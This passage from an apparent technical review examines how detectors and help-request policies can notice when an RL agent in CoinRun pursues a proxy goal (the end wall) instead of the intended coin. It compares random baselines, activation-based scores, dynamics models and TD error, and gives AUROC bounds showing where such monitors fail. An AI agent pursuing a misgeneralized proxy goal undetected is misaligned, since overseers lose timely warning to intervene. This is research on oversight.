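A detector that asks for help in the same share of levels beats this line only if handing over control helps more in the levels it selects than in an average level. If AFHP counts levels, the ensemble and Deep SVDD failed to pick out the levels where the agent most needed help, or asked too late for the help to be useful.

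The ensemble's result is what one would expect if separately trained agents had all learned to run to the wall. Plaut reports the returns but not how much the networks disagreed, so the result doesn't confirm that explanation. Alternatively, large networks of the same design might have disagreed about the wrong things, such as unfamiliar platforms, and asked for help where the agent was doing fine.

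Good timing could raise the return only modestly. Plaut's plot of the returns spans only about 8.2 to 9.6 points. Since the coin is worth 10 points, this suggests that even the unaided agent collected it in roughly four levels out of five, presumably often by running into it by chance. Some of the remaining failures may have nothing to do with the coin's position, since the agent collected the coin only about 95% of the time in training. A detector could therefore add perhaps one and a half points at most, and some of that gain could come from preventing ordinary accidents.

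### Two rules called "random"

In both studies, established detectors failed to beat random requests for help, but the studies define "random" differently. Trinh and Plaut's random baseline makes a random draw at every step, as Heuristic does in the later study, while the later study's Random makes one draw per level.

| | Trinh and Plaut (2024) | Czempin and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| One request brings | One action | The mentor for the rest of the level |
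| "Random" means | A draw at every time step | One draw at the start of the level |
| A draw at every step | Beat the action scores, about equal to Deep SVDD | One of the two best methods |
| Maximum probability | Worse than a draw at every step | One of the two best methods |
| Deep SVDD | About equal to a draw at every step | No better than one draw at the start |

Deciding at random at every step whether to ask for help does well in both columns. Maximum probability ranks below this random baseline in the first column but joins the top group in the second, where Deep SVDD falls behind. The change in the handover rule could explain both shifts, although neither study tests this.

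Where the agent asks for help explains the result for maximum probability. If it still asks mainly at the wall, as in 2024, a single request now lets the mentor walk back to the coin, and the agent can't undo that by running right again on the next step. The same late request is now much more useful, even though the detector is no better at recognizing a displaced coin.

Under permanent handover, a false alarm from Deep SVDD takes up the mentor's time for the rest of the level, rather than for one step as in 2024. Deep SVDD's score may also depend largely on scenery that stays the same throughout a level. If so, the score would cross the threshold near the start or not at all, which amounts to a single random draw per level. At the wall, the agent sees nearly the same picture repeatedly, so a score below the threshold could stay there for hundreds of steps, whereas independent draws at each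 step would eventually produce a request.

The studies may differ in other ways that affect the ranking, including how they count requests. Trinh and Plaut define AFHP as a share of time steps, whereas Plaut's agenda describes it only as how often the agent asks for help. Suppose the mentor takes over at step 240 of a 300-step level. AFHP would be 100% if it counts levels, but 20% if it counts the steps under the mentor's control. Counting steps would therefore make detectors that ask late appear to use less help. Running the same agent and detectors under both handover rules, and counting requests the same way, would show how much of the change in ranking comes from the handover rule.

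### A fixed chance at every step

Heuristic can select useful levels without looking at them because levels that go badly last longer. If it asks with probability q at each step, the probability that it has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

At 1% per step, the probability of having asked for help is 0.33 by step 40 and 0.87 by step 200. If the agent runs into the coin at step 40, the level usually ends before any request. If it misses the coin and gets stuck at the wall, a request is almost certain before the limit of 1,000 steps. Plaut compares the rule to a person thinking that they have worked on a task for a while without solving it and should probably ask for help. However, the chance of asking at each step stays at 1%, so only the cumulative probability rises with time.

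The same formula gave the probability of a false alarm in a 200-step level with a threshold at the 99th percentile. Heuristic is in effect a detector that has a 1% false alarm rate and can't detect anything, but that is enough to make it useful in CoinRun when handover is permanent.

An invented example shows how useful asking for help can be. Suppose the agent runs into the coin at step 40 in 85% of levels. In the other 15%, it passes a coin on a ledge at step 40, reaches the wall at step 200 and stays there until the 1,000-step limit. The mentor always gets the coin if it has at least 200 steps left. The last column uses the same setup, except that touching the wall kills the character.

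| Rule | Levels with a request, harmless wall | Average return, harmless wall | Average return, deadly wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| One draw at the start, 43% | 43% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1% chance at every step | 43% | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.1% chance at every step | 13% | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| Ask at step 300 | 15% | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Ask at the divergence point | 15% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With a harmless wall, the 1% rule rescues nearly every level that the agent would have lost. A single draw at the start leads to a request in the same share of levels but rescues fewer than half of the levels that would have been lost. A rule that waits until step 300 does even better than the 1% rule, because it asks the mentor for help only in levels that have gone wrong. It matches a perfect detector of the divergence point on both requests and return, although it doesn't use the screen and asks 260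 steps late.

### When late help is too late

Late help works in this example because reaching the wall only wastes time. The coin stays where it was, the character is still alive, and the mentor has time to go back.

If the wall kills the character on contact, the rule that waits until step 300 never triggers a request for help, because the level has already ended. A detector that responds only to a bare wall would also fail. Requesting help at the divergence point still succeeds in every level.

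Plaut writes that Heuristic works only because pursuing the wrong goal is neutral in CoinRun. This claim is slightly too strong when the agent asks for help often. In the example, under the 1% rule, the agent still asks the mentor before it reaches the deadly wall in 87% of the dangerous levels, but it also asks in a third of the levels that would have gone well. At 0.1% per step, it doesn't ask in most of those levels, but it asks in time in only 18% of the dangerous ones. So Plaut's objection holds where help has to be rare, which is the main reason for having a detector.

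Plaut suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. This would test the value of early alarms much better, because detecting the stall would no longer be enough to earn the full reward. A detector might still increase the reward by preventing ordinary deaths, so an experimenter would have to count deaths at the wall separately from those caused by enemies.

An agent could also ask for help when an action looks irreversible, even if the situation looks familiar. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), which Trinh and Plaut cite, trained agents to ask about states or actions they predict may be irreversible. This could prompt an agent to ask for help at a deadly wall even if it had no doubt about its goal. But it requires additional training, and Trinh and Plaut wanted methods that work on agents that are already trained.

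### Return and timing

Return measures how useful the requests for help were, which depends on when the detector responded, the mentor's skill, the handover rule and how much mistakes matter in the game. A high or low return therefore doesn't show whether the detector's score rose when the two goals diverged. For example, a detector could respond to every displaced coin and still have a low return if the mentor took only one action per request and couldn't reach the coin.

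Trinh and Plaut examined the agent's runs and provide direct evidence of when it asked for help, though this evidence is largely qualitative. They report that requests based on action scores came mostly at the wall and rarely at the coin, but don't give the share at each place. For Deep SVDD on activations, they report no correlation with the coin's appearance, but give neither a coefficient nor a margin of error. They would probably have noticed a strong relation, but could easily have missed a weak one or a rise in the score too small to cross the threshold.

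Plaut's account of the later study gives returns and asking rates but not the timing of requests for help. The idea that maximum probability succeeded there by asking at the wall therefore rests on the 2024 observations, which were made with a different handover rule.

A more exact test would compare two copies of the same level, one with the coin at the wall and the other with it on a ledge halfway along. If both characters took the same actions, the two runs would look identical until one of the coins came into view. An experimenter could subtract the detector's score in one run from its score in the other at each step and see whether the difference grew when a coin came into view, at the divergence point or only at the wall. Unusual platforms and backgrounds would affect both runs equally, so their effects couldn't be mistaken for a response to the coin.

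## Whether the agent's activations contain the needed information

In a paired test of this kind, a detector's score can change when the coin comes into view only if its input changes too. For many detectors, that input is the agent's latent representation, here the activations of the policy's penultimate layer. If the activations are the same for a ledge with a coin and for the same ledge without one, no formula or threshold applied to them can distinguish the two frames.

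Activations will rarely be exactly equal in practice, so it helps to measure how much they overlap.

### An upper limit on AUROC

Let P be the distribution of activations in training and Q their distribution in the test. The total variation distance T is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of activations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of activations, so its detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most T. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) traces this bound to Le Cam's lemma, a standard result on how well any test can tell two distributions apart. With T = 0.1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector catches at most 11% of novel frames.

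This limits the AUROC as well. If x is the false alarm rate, the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate can never rise above x + T, or above 1, which caps the area under it:

AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(x + T, 1) dx = 1/2 + T − T²/2

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves this bound to argue that machine-written text will become hard to spot, but the proof works for any two distributions, including distributions of activations. At T = 0.1, the AUROC is at most 0.595. An AUROC of 0.9 requires T to be at least 0.55, and catching 90% of novel frames with 1% false alarms requires T to be at least 0.89.

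The bound is often higher than the AUROC any detector can achieve. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) presents the formula as the exact AUROC of the best possible detector, which is true only for some pairs of distributions. Suppose there are two kinds of activations, and the first kind occurs in 50% of familiar frames and 60% of novel ones. Then T is 0.1, and the best AUROC is 0.55. In general, the best detector's AUROC lies between 1/2 + T/2 and the bound.

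The network computes its activations from the image, so T can be smaller for activations than for images, but not larger. Frames with a coin on a ledge and open ground to its right never occur in training, so T is 1 for images of that kind. For their activations, T could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

T also depends on which frames an experimenter compares. If the displaced coin is on the screen for only 3% of a test episode and the rest looks like training, T is 0.03 for the whole episode, even if the frames with the coin are perfectly recognizable. Comparing only the frames at the divergence point with all training frames inflates T, because nearly all of those frames show ledges and most training frames don't. T would then be large even for a network that ignored coins completely. To measure information about the coin, the experimenter has to compare frames that differ only in the coin.

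### Why activations may shift later

Even if an agent's activations don't encode the coin, they can still become unusual, because missing the coin changes where the agent goes next. The clearest example is when the agent stalls at the bare wall for hundreds of steps.

Suppose that 2% of training steps are right next to the wall, and that in a test episode the agent spends 850 of 1,000 steps there. T is then at least 0.83, so the best detector has an AUROC of at least 0.915, even if it has no information about the coin. This may be why the action scores in CoinRun led the agent to ask for help mostly at the wall.

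Small differences can also add up over time. If T is 0.1 for a single sample, the inequalities in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* imply that it is at least 0.98 for 1,000 independent samples taken together. Successive frames of an agent pushing against a wall add much less because they are nearly the same sample repeated. If T is 0 for every frame and the agent visits the same places in the same order as in training, combining frames reveals no difference.

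### Help policies trained on the test levels

After finding that their detectors did no better than requesting help at random, Trinh and Plaut investigated what the activations contain. They trained two policies with PPO on the test levels to decide at each step whether the agent or the mentor should act. They call these policies skylines because they are meant to show how well a help-seeking rule could do under ideal conditions. Designers couldn't use skylines in practice, since training them requires having the deployment levels in advance. One skyline received the raw image, and the other received the agent's latent representation.

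Both skylines did far better than every other method, including random requests. They also did better than the mentor playing alone, which had trained on the same kind of level, so part of their advantage must come from something other than handing control to an agent that pursues the coin. Perhaps each of the two agents avoids some accidents that the other would have. A high return is therefore weak evidence that a skyline recognizes coins, and the timing of its help requests is more informative.

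The image skyline triggered requests to the mentor on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and 0% with it absent. Every test level has a coin, so "present" presumably means visible on the screen. If the coin is visible for 30 steps, a rate of 11.4% amounts to three or four actions by the mentor, which can be enough for a jump. The latent skyline triggered requests on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. These requests tended to occur near ledges, whether or not there was a coin.

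Asking the mentor for help near ledges is a good strategy on these levels. Trinh and Plaut confirmed that a sizable share of the skylines' training data had the coin on a ledge, where the agent might jump over it without help. If the mentor takes over at every ledge, it collects those coins, so the skyline doesn't need to detect which ledges have one.

A novelty detector could not have found this strategy, because ledges are common in ordinary levels. The latent skyline learned from rewards on the test levels that ledges matter, and a detector built before deployment doesn't have those rewards. The skyline's high return is therefore not evidence that a better novelty score on the same activations would succeed.

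### Does the agent represent the coin?

Trinh and Plaut infer from these results that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This would explain why neither action scores nor activation-based Deep SVDD responded to it. However, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the coin is hard to read from one layer of one agent.

The main difficulty is that the skyline could do well without using the coin. PPO trained it to maximize return, and asking near ledges already earned a high return. A policy that does well without some piece of information may never learn to use it, so ignoring the coin does not show that the skyline's input lacked information about it. The original CoinRun agent also ignores the coin, although the coin is plainly visible in the image it receives.

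The image skyline weakens this objection to the inference. It was trained in the same way on the same levels, and the ledges were just as visible to it, yet it learned to rely on the coin. Something about the activations made the coin less likely to be learned as a cue. The activations might not encode the coin, or they might mix it with other features so that it takes longer to learn to separate. The two skylines can't distinguish these possibilities without a direct test of the activations.

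For any rule that asks with some probability given its input, the difference between its average asking rates in two sets of frames can't exceed T. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) states the general form of this inequality. If the asking rates here are averages over frames and the skyline has no memory, T between activations with and without a coin on the screen is at least 0.134 − 0.061 = 0.073, apart from sampling error. The two sets of activations therefore differ somewhat, but this isn't evidence that the agent represents coins, because frames with a coin may simply show different scenery. Trinh and Plaut write that the latent skyline "does not depend at all on the coin's location". Since the asking rates differ, that is a claim about cause, which the averages can't establish.

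There is some evidence from other CoinRun agents that coins do affect the penultimate layer. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained missed a visible coin slightly less often than an invisible one. An agent's action probabilities depend on the image only through its penultimate activations, so the coin must have changed that agent's activations in at least some frames. The difference in miss rates was small, though, and practically absent in Shah and colleagues' agent.

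*Understanding RL Vision* examines a CoinRun agent trained with PPO for around 2 billion time steps, looking for directions in its activations that respond to recognizable objects. One direction in the third of five convolutional layers responded strongly to coins. The other layers were much harder to interpret. The penultimate layer, which has 512 units, comes four layers after the third convolutional layer, and features are mixed a good deal in between.

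Some information about the coin did reach the network's last 512 units. The network once responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin, and its estimate of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. The value estimate and the action probabilities are both computed from those 512 units, so the units must have changed too. However, the shape was next to a wall, and in the critic that Langosco and colleagues trained, a visible coin made no discernible difference. A network might respond to a coin beside a wall but hardly at all to a coin on a ledge, and early detection needs a response to the coin on the ledge.

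Even a strong response to coins in ordinary levels would be difficult to interpret, because coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. The network can therefore split their effect on its value estimate almost arbitrarily. *Understanding RL Vision* gives the example of a value estimate that should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and the estimate would be much the same. The coin direction was also learned only from coins in the right half of the screen, because touching a coin ended the level. Its response may not carry over to a coin that the agent has just run past, which appears in the left half.

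An experimenter could test this directly, with little compute, by taking frames with a coin on a ledge, painting over the coin, and passing both versions through the network. If the penultimate activations were identical, no detector that reads them one frame at a time could respond to the coin. If they differed, the experimenter could train a linear classifier (a probe) to tell the two versions apart on some levels and test it on others. Repeating this for each layer would show where the information fades. A successful probe would still not be a working detector, because it has the advantage of training on examples of displaced coins. Li and colleagues' "oracle" for image classifiers had the same advantage.

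### When different inputs share the same features

In the extreme case, which research on image classifiers calls feature collapse, a network maps novel inputs to regions of feature space that familiar inputs already occupy (*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, 2021). The novel inputs then receive ordinary distance scores. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) attributes feature collapse to incentives in training. A network may not learn to map two kinds of input differently if the training task never required it.

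In CoinRun, running right was correct for both the coin and the wall next to it. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links feature collapse to neural collapse, in which a classifier's features for images of the same class become nearly identical. If actions play the role of classes in an agent, frames that call for running right would tend to move together, with or without a coin. (Nobody in these studies measured this in an agent.)

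The usual remedy restricts how much a network f can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs:

K_L · d_I(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_F(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d_I(x₁, x₂)

Here d_I is a distance between inputs, d_F is a distance between their features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The left-hand side rules out feature collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features. But the required difference between features depends on d_I, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable distance can be hard to choose for high-dimensional data.

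Pixel distance is a poor measure for CoinRun. Suppose a coin changes 25 of the 4,096 pixels and new wallpaper changes 2,000, each by the same amount. In Euclidean distance, the wallpaper changes the image about nine times as much as the coin. The constraint then guarantees that the network registers the coin, but its guarantee for the wallpaper is about nine times as strong. A distance based on meaning would be better, and *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* calls for one, but someone would first have to define it.

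### Evidence from 19 environments

Danesh and colleagues compared images with activations on a much larger scale in YRC-Bench, a set of tasks for studying when an agent should yield control to a mentor and when to take it back. It covers 3 grid mazes from MiniGrid, 11 Procgen games, and 5 robot tasks from CLIPort, in which a simulated arm follows language instructions. They trained and tested more than 2,600 help policies.

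At each step, the help policy receives the environment's reward, minus a penalty if the mentor acts. The penalty is a fraction α of the mentor's average reward per step, so when α = 1, letting the mentor play the whole task gives a total reward of about zero. The benchmark ranks methods by the area under the curve of average return against α, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single value of α.

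Like the skylines, the benchmark's "oracle" policies learn with PPO on the test tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, oracles that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the agent's hidden features or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller in MiniGrid, where observations are compact symbolic descriptions of a grid and the agent's features probably contain most of the needed information.

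This is consistent with the view that an agent's activations lack useful information, but also with the view that the information is present and hard to use. An oracle given the image can learn whatever features help it decide when to ask, while an oracle given only hidden features must rely on what the agent learned for another purpose. Danesh and colleagues conclude only that the agent doesn't acquire "helpful, easily extractable uncertainty information" just from learning to act.

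A detector can fail even when its input contains enough information. In a robot task that involved packing pairs of objects into boxes, an oracle trained on the test tasks scored 0.83 using only the agent's action probabilities. The best method without access to the test tasks, which applied a threshold to an action score, scored 0.73. The probabilities evidently contained a pattern that indicated when help was worthwhile, but a single summary such as the maximum or the entropy missed it.

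Action scores beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, with the largest margins in Procgen and CLIPort, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to Deep SVDD. Danesh and colleagues left all its settings at the software library's defaults. They also spaced its candidate thresholds evenly between the lowest and highest scores, whereas they used percentiles for the action scores. If a few frames had extreme scores, most of the evenly spaced thresholds would fall where there was hardly any data. In one passage of the appendix, the agent also asks for help when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which would be backwards if the code did the same.

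YRC-Bench includes CoinRun but does not use it to test goal misgeneralization. The agent trains on the easy version of the game and is tested on the hard version, with the coin at the end of the level in both. Pursuing the coin (the intended goal) and pursuing the wall (the proxy) still lead to the same behavior, so the results measure how well detectors predict ordinary failures on harder levels. The other Procgen games also change only the difficulty, and the robot tasks introduce new shapes and colors.

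Even for ordinary failures in CoinRun, some of the shortfall came from a poor choice of threshold rather than from missing information. In most environments, it made little difference whether Danesh and colleagues selected a method's settings with a simulated test or with the real test tasks, but CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions.

### Would a separate encoder help?

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers. If the agent's encoder leaves out information about the coin because reward never depended on the coin separately, designers could give the detector another encoder trained without reward. This second encoder might learn from CoinRun images alone (self-supervised learning) or come pretrained on a large collection of photographs.

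Existing results are discouraging about simply giving the detector a network separate from the agent's. Deep SVDD on raw images already has one, and in Trinh and Plaut's test it only barely outperformed the action scores. The image skyline used the same images and asked for help only when the coin was on the screen. The images therefore contained the needed information, but nothing made Deep SVDD give the coin more weight than everything else that varies. A new encoder can only make the relevant information in the image easier to detect with a score.

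Whether the activations contain the coin's position depends on how the network learns. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct images. A coin of 25 pixels accounts for about 0.6% of the image, so leaving it out adds little reconstruction error, and in training the autoencoder can guess the coin's position from the wall. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that adding a reconstruction objective to image classifiers didn't prevent feature collapse. Constraints on distance did reduce it, mostly because of connections that let a layer's input bypass the layer. But those constraints bring back the problem with pixel distances, where a change of wallpaper can count for more than a moved coin.

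Another kind of self-supervised training gives the encoder two altered copies of each image and rewards similar outputs. By choosing the alterations, the designers also choose what the encoder will ignore. Randomly recoloring the background would make it less sensitive to wallpaper, which is desirable, but randomly blanking out small patches might make it less sensitive to coins.

Using a pretrained encoder avoids training on levels where the coin never moves. Zohrabi and colleagues' experiments suggest this could help, because further training on Waterbirds made distance scores on a broadly pretrained network worse. But a network trained on photographs may not respond much to a tiny coin in a 64 by 64 pixel game, and Trinh and Plaut didn't test one. Taking activations from an earlier layer of the agent, such as the one where *Understanding RL Vision* located the coin direction, would take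 less compute.

All these options retain more of the image, and most of what they retain has nothing to do with the goal. This costs detection even when nothing else about the level is new, because extra dimensions raise the threshold of a Mahalanobis score here just as they do for the agent's own activations. If a displaced coin shifts a normally distributed encoding by four standard deviations in one direction, a detector with 5% false alarms catches about 43% of such frames with 50 dimensions, but only about 13% with 512. (These are illustrative figures.)

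When the wallpaper changes, a detector that uses a richer encoder also raises alarms that one based on the agent's own activations might not, because the agent may have correctly learned to ignore the background. Combining the two, by flagging frames that look unusual in the separate encoder's features but normal in the agent's activations, would detect new things that the agent is ignoring. These include both the displaced coin and new wallpaper, and only the intended goal determines which of them the agent is right to ignore.

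An encoder that listed the objects on the screen and their positions would come closest to solving both problems. It would leave out the wallpaper and make "coin far from wall" as simple to express as "coin beside wall". But its designers would have to decide in advance which objects to list. That is easy in CoinRun because the experimenters already know that the coin is what matters.

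## Detecting divergence from sequences of states and missing rewards

A detector that scores each frame separately can't detect that a coin has left the screen uncollected, or that the level has continued after the agent reached the end wall, because the evidence is in the order of events. A detector can use that order by predicting the next state and checking the prediction, comparing the last few steps with sequences from training, or checking whether the expected reward has arrived.

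### Predicting the next state

A dynamics model is a network that learns from ordinary play to predict the next state from the current state and action. If the model is f, a simple anomaly score is the squared prediction error:

e_t = ‖s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t)‖²

If gravity doubles, a jumping character lands sooner than predicted, and the prediction error rises within a few steps. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced RIQN, an early detector of this kind, and a set of tasks with altered dynamics to test it on. Haider and colleagues later built PEDM, a detector that uses an ensemble of dynamics models, each of which outputs a probability distribution over next states. PEDM became a common baseline.

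Moving the coin leaves CoinRun's dynamics unchanged, and the coin still scrolls across the screen with the rest of the scenery. The prediction error should therefore stay normal at the divergence point, whichever action the agent takes. (This and the other applications to CoinRun below are untested inferences.) If the agent touches the displaced coin, the level ends in an unusual place, but by then the agent has achieved the intended goal. If it reaches the wall instead, the level doesn't end. A model that predicts only the next picture may not detect this, since a character pushing against a wall is easy to predict.

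The right-hand edge of the screen could provide an earlier signal. In training, the wall came into view just after the coin, so a model that had learned this order would predict a wall where there was open ground. But the scenery entering there differs in every level, so squared errors are always high. A model that outputs probabilities could distinguish a confident prediction that failed from an uncertain one. It would also have to represent the coin, and it would raise an alarm even when the coin lay directly in the agent's path.

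Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use a model that summarizes the history of play as h_t and encodes the current image x_t as z_t. Let p be the model's distribution for z_t given both the history and the image. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The detector treats a step as familiar if

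KL[p ‖ p(z_t | h_t)] ≤ KL[p ‖ p(z_t | h_0)] − KL[p ‖ p(z_t | h_0, x_t)]

where h_0 is an empty history. The left-hand side is the surprise, or how much the image changes what the model expected from the history. The right-hand side is how much the image helps when the model has no history. When the surprise is larger, the detector raises a flag, so nobody has to tune a threshold.

The false alarm rate was at most about 1% in every environment tested, compared with 17% to 43% for RIQN on Atari games. The detector flagged invisible cars in a road-crossing game almost at once, but took an average of 53 steps to flag a boxer's disabled arm. The policy's entropy was only weakly related to the surprise, and Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a novel transition may be undetectable from the policy alone. That fits the poor timing of the action scores in CoinRun.

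One of their tests resembles the stall at the wall. In a small grid world, they changed the goal so that reaching it no longer completed the task, and counted only interactions with this fake goal as novel. The detector's accuracy was 0.49, and RIQN's was 0.21. The detector was flagging views of the door from its far side, which the agent had no reason to look at during training. When the agent had trained from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91. A dynamics model for CoinRun could make the same mistake, because its training data would contain nothing that happens after the agent reaches the coin. If a mentor walked the character back from the wall, the model might rate that movement as novel as the stall.

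### What transition estimation guarantees

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim a guarantee on detection as well as good average performance. They train five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state into a short code and reconstruct it using the current state as context. The reconstruction error should be small for common transitions and large for rare or impossible ones.

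They tested the detector in four simulated control tasks, where they changed physical constants such as gravity and mass or randomly perturbed the agent's actions. They also tested whether it flagged states the agent had rarely visited, such as very high speeds. Its overall AUROC ranged from 0.759 for balancing a pole to 0.875 for a four-legged robot. PEDM scored lower in all four tasks, ranging from 0.648 to 0.799.

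The detection guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the method can also flag most ordinary transitions. Prashant and colleagues record reconstruction errors on ordinary transitions. For a guaranteed detection rate of 95%, they set the threshold at the 5th percentile of these errors and flag a transition when all five networks' errors are above it. But each network's error is also above the threshold on 95% of ordinary transitions. The method therefore flags 95% of ordinary transitions if the networks always agree, and about 77% if their errors are independent. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate, and they use several networks to reduce it.

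This calculation uses no novel transitions, so it can't determine the detection rate for them. The promised 95% rate applies to them only if their errors are at least as large as those of ordinary transitions, and even then, requiring all five networks to agree can push the rate below 95%. If displaced coins produce ordinary errors, the detector flags them exactly as often as it flags familiar levels, so it could detect most of them and still be useless for telling the two apart.

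Prashant and colleagues also assume that the reward attached to each state is the same in training and deployment, which holds in CoinRun even when the coin moves.

### Patterns in a window of steps

Prediction error over a single step can also miss faults that build up slowly. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of dirt on a camera lens, which distorts a whole series of readings in the same direction. Their detector, DEXTER, looks for such patterns in three stages:

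1. It takes the last ten states and treats each dimension of the state, such as the angle of a pole, as a separate time series.
2. It computes hundreds of statistics for each series, including its median, its number of peaks and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones.
3. It passes the statistics for each dimension to an isolation forest and averages the resulting scores.

An isolation forest consists of many trees that split the training data at random values. An unusual point tends to end up alone after a few splits, so a short path through the trees gives a high anomaly score.

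In the main tests, the agents trained with random noise that was independent from step to step, and partway through a test episode the noise became correlated over time. When the noise affected only the observations, DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 settings, with scores from 0.60 to 0.99, while PEDM averaged 0.59. PEDM did better on large, sudden changes to the physics. When a strong force acted on a cart balancing a pole, PEDM had an AUROC of 1.0 and raised an alarm after about one step. DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.56 and a recorded delay of 200 steps, the value used when a detector never raises an alarm.

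To turn scores into alarms, Nasvytis and colleagues add up small excesses over time with a method called CUSUM. If A_t is the current score and Ā its average on ordinary play, the running total is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā)

The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold that only 1% of ordinary episodes reach. This controls false alarms per episode, which matters more to a mentor than the rate per step. But it also makes long events easier to detect than short ones. If the threshold is 1, a stall that raises the score by 0.02 per step sets off the alarm after about 50 steps at the wall. A displaced coin that is on the screen for 30 steps has to raise the score by more than 0.033 per step on average, and near that minimum the alarm comes only as the coin disappears.

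Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace DEXTER's 794 statistics per dimension with two. One is the average over the window. The other is the similarity between the last value in the window and the earlier ones:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences, and s and σ are constants. Training DEEDEE took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. With correlated noise in the observations, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 6 of 12 tests and tied in one. When the noise affected the dynamics, DEEDEE's AUROC was higher in 10 of 12. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE outperformed PEDM in all 12 observation tests, but their table contains one exception, where DEEDEE scored 0.82 and PEDM scored 0.87. They offer no detection guarantee, and tuning σ takes an extra 100 episodes.

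They are unsure why two such simple features can detect correlated noise. The window average offers a partial explanation. Ten independent noise values with a standard deviation of 1 have an average with a standard deviation of about 0.32, because positive and negative values cancel. If each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, there is much less cancellation and the figure is about 0.92. A large average is therefore much more common after the change. (This is an illustrative calculation.)

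None of these tests moved a goal, and the design of both detectors suggests that they would have trouble detecting a moved coin. They score each dimension separately, so they can't directly represent a relation between the coin and the wall. They also average the scores over all dimensions, and a small coin would occupy very few of the dimensions in a raw image.

Even with an ideal input, DEEDEE would not raise the alarm early. Suppose one dimension is 1 when a coin is on the screen and 0 otherwise. In training, it changes from 0 to 1 near the end of a level and stays there until the level ends. A displaced coin produces the same pattern at first, and the series becomes unusual only when it returns to 0, after the agent has missed the coin. At the wall, DEEDEE might respond to the lack of movement, because if the picture freezes for ten steps, d is 0 and k is at its maximum in every dimension.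 But it might respond in the same way to an agent waiting for an enemy to pass.

### Reward that fails to arrive

In CoinRun, the most direct evidence of failure at the wall is that the agent hasn't received its 10 points. The temporal-difference (TD) error expresses this as a number. With reward r_t, discount γ and value estimate V, it is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Many training algorithms reduce this error to improve the value estimate. *DeepADMR* (2023), a paper on anomalies in wireless network routing, computes the error during deployment to measure surprise. A large error suggests that the next state or the reward differs from what the value network learned to predict.

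Suppose a CoinRun agent stands at a bare wall, its value estimate is stuck at 9.5, and γ is 0.99. With no reward, the error at each step is

δ = 0 + 0.99 × 9.5 − 9.5 = −0.095

That is too small to stand out. Even the background shape that a CoinRun network mistook for a coin, in *Understanding RL Vision*, moved the estimate about three times as much. Adding up the errors makes the failure clearer. If each later error is discounted by another factor of 0.99, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the total over 100 steps is

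9.5 × (0.99¹⁰⁰ − 1) ≈ −6.0

So the agent has lost about 6 of the 9.5 points it expected when it arrived, purely through delay.

The size of this signal depends on the discount factor. With the 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, the error is −0.0095 per step and about −0.9 over 100 steps. It takes 1,000 steps, the full time limit of the original game, to reach −6.0. Without discounting, the error stays at zero however long the agent waits, because each estimate of 9.5 is followed by another and the formula has no term for a level that should have ended. At the wall, the accumulated error therefore works as a timer, much like the rule under which the agent asks for help with a fixed probability at every step.

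A larger error requires the value estimate to change. If the critic had learned to value the coin, its estimate might fall from 9.5 to 8 as the coin left the screen, giving an error of about −1.6. This error would come just after the miss, while the coin was still nearby. But the critic that Langosco and colleagues trained valued the end wall instead. With such a critic, the TD error gives no warning when the coin appears, when the two goals diverge or when the agent misses the coin. A critic that assigned a low value to a bare wall would produce clear evidence in the form of one large error, but only when the agent reached the wall.

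The calculation also requires a reward signal during deployment. CoinRun provides one automatically, but in other environments the reward may come from human judges or from instruments that exist only in training. Designers could use a network to predict the reward instead, but if the network was trained on the same levels as the agent, it may have learned the same proxy. If it predicted a reward of 0.095 points for each step at the wall, the TD error in the example would be zero.

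When rewards are available, designers can also test whether the rewards have fallen over many episodes. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) uses a fixed agent's rewards in ordinary episodes to estimate how they vary and correlate over time. Its test then gives less weight to noisier time steps. In a task of keeping a pendulum upright, this test detected increased penalties for movement every time, usually within a few episodes, while a test on the plain average missed even a tripling of the penalty.

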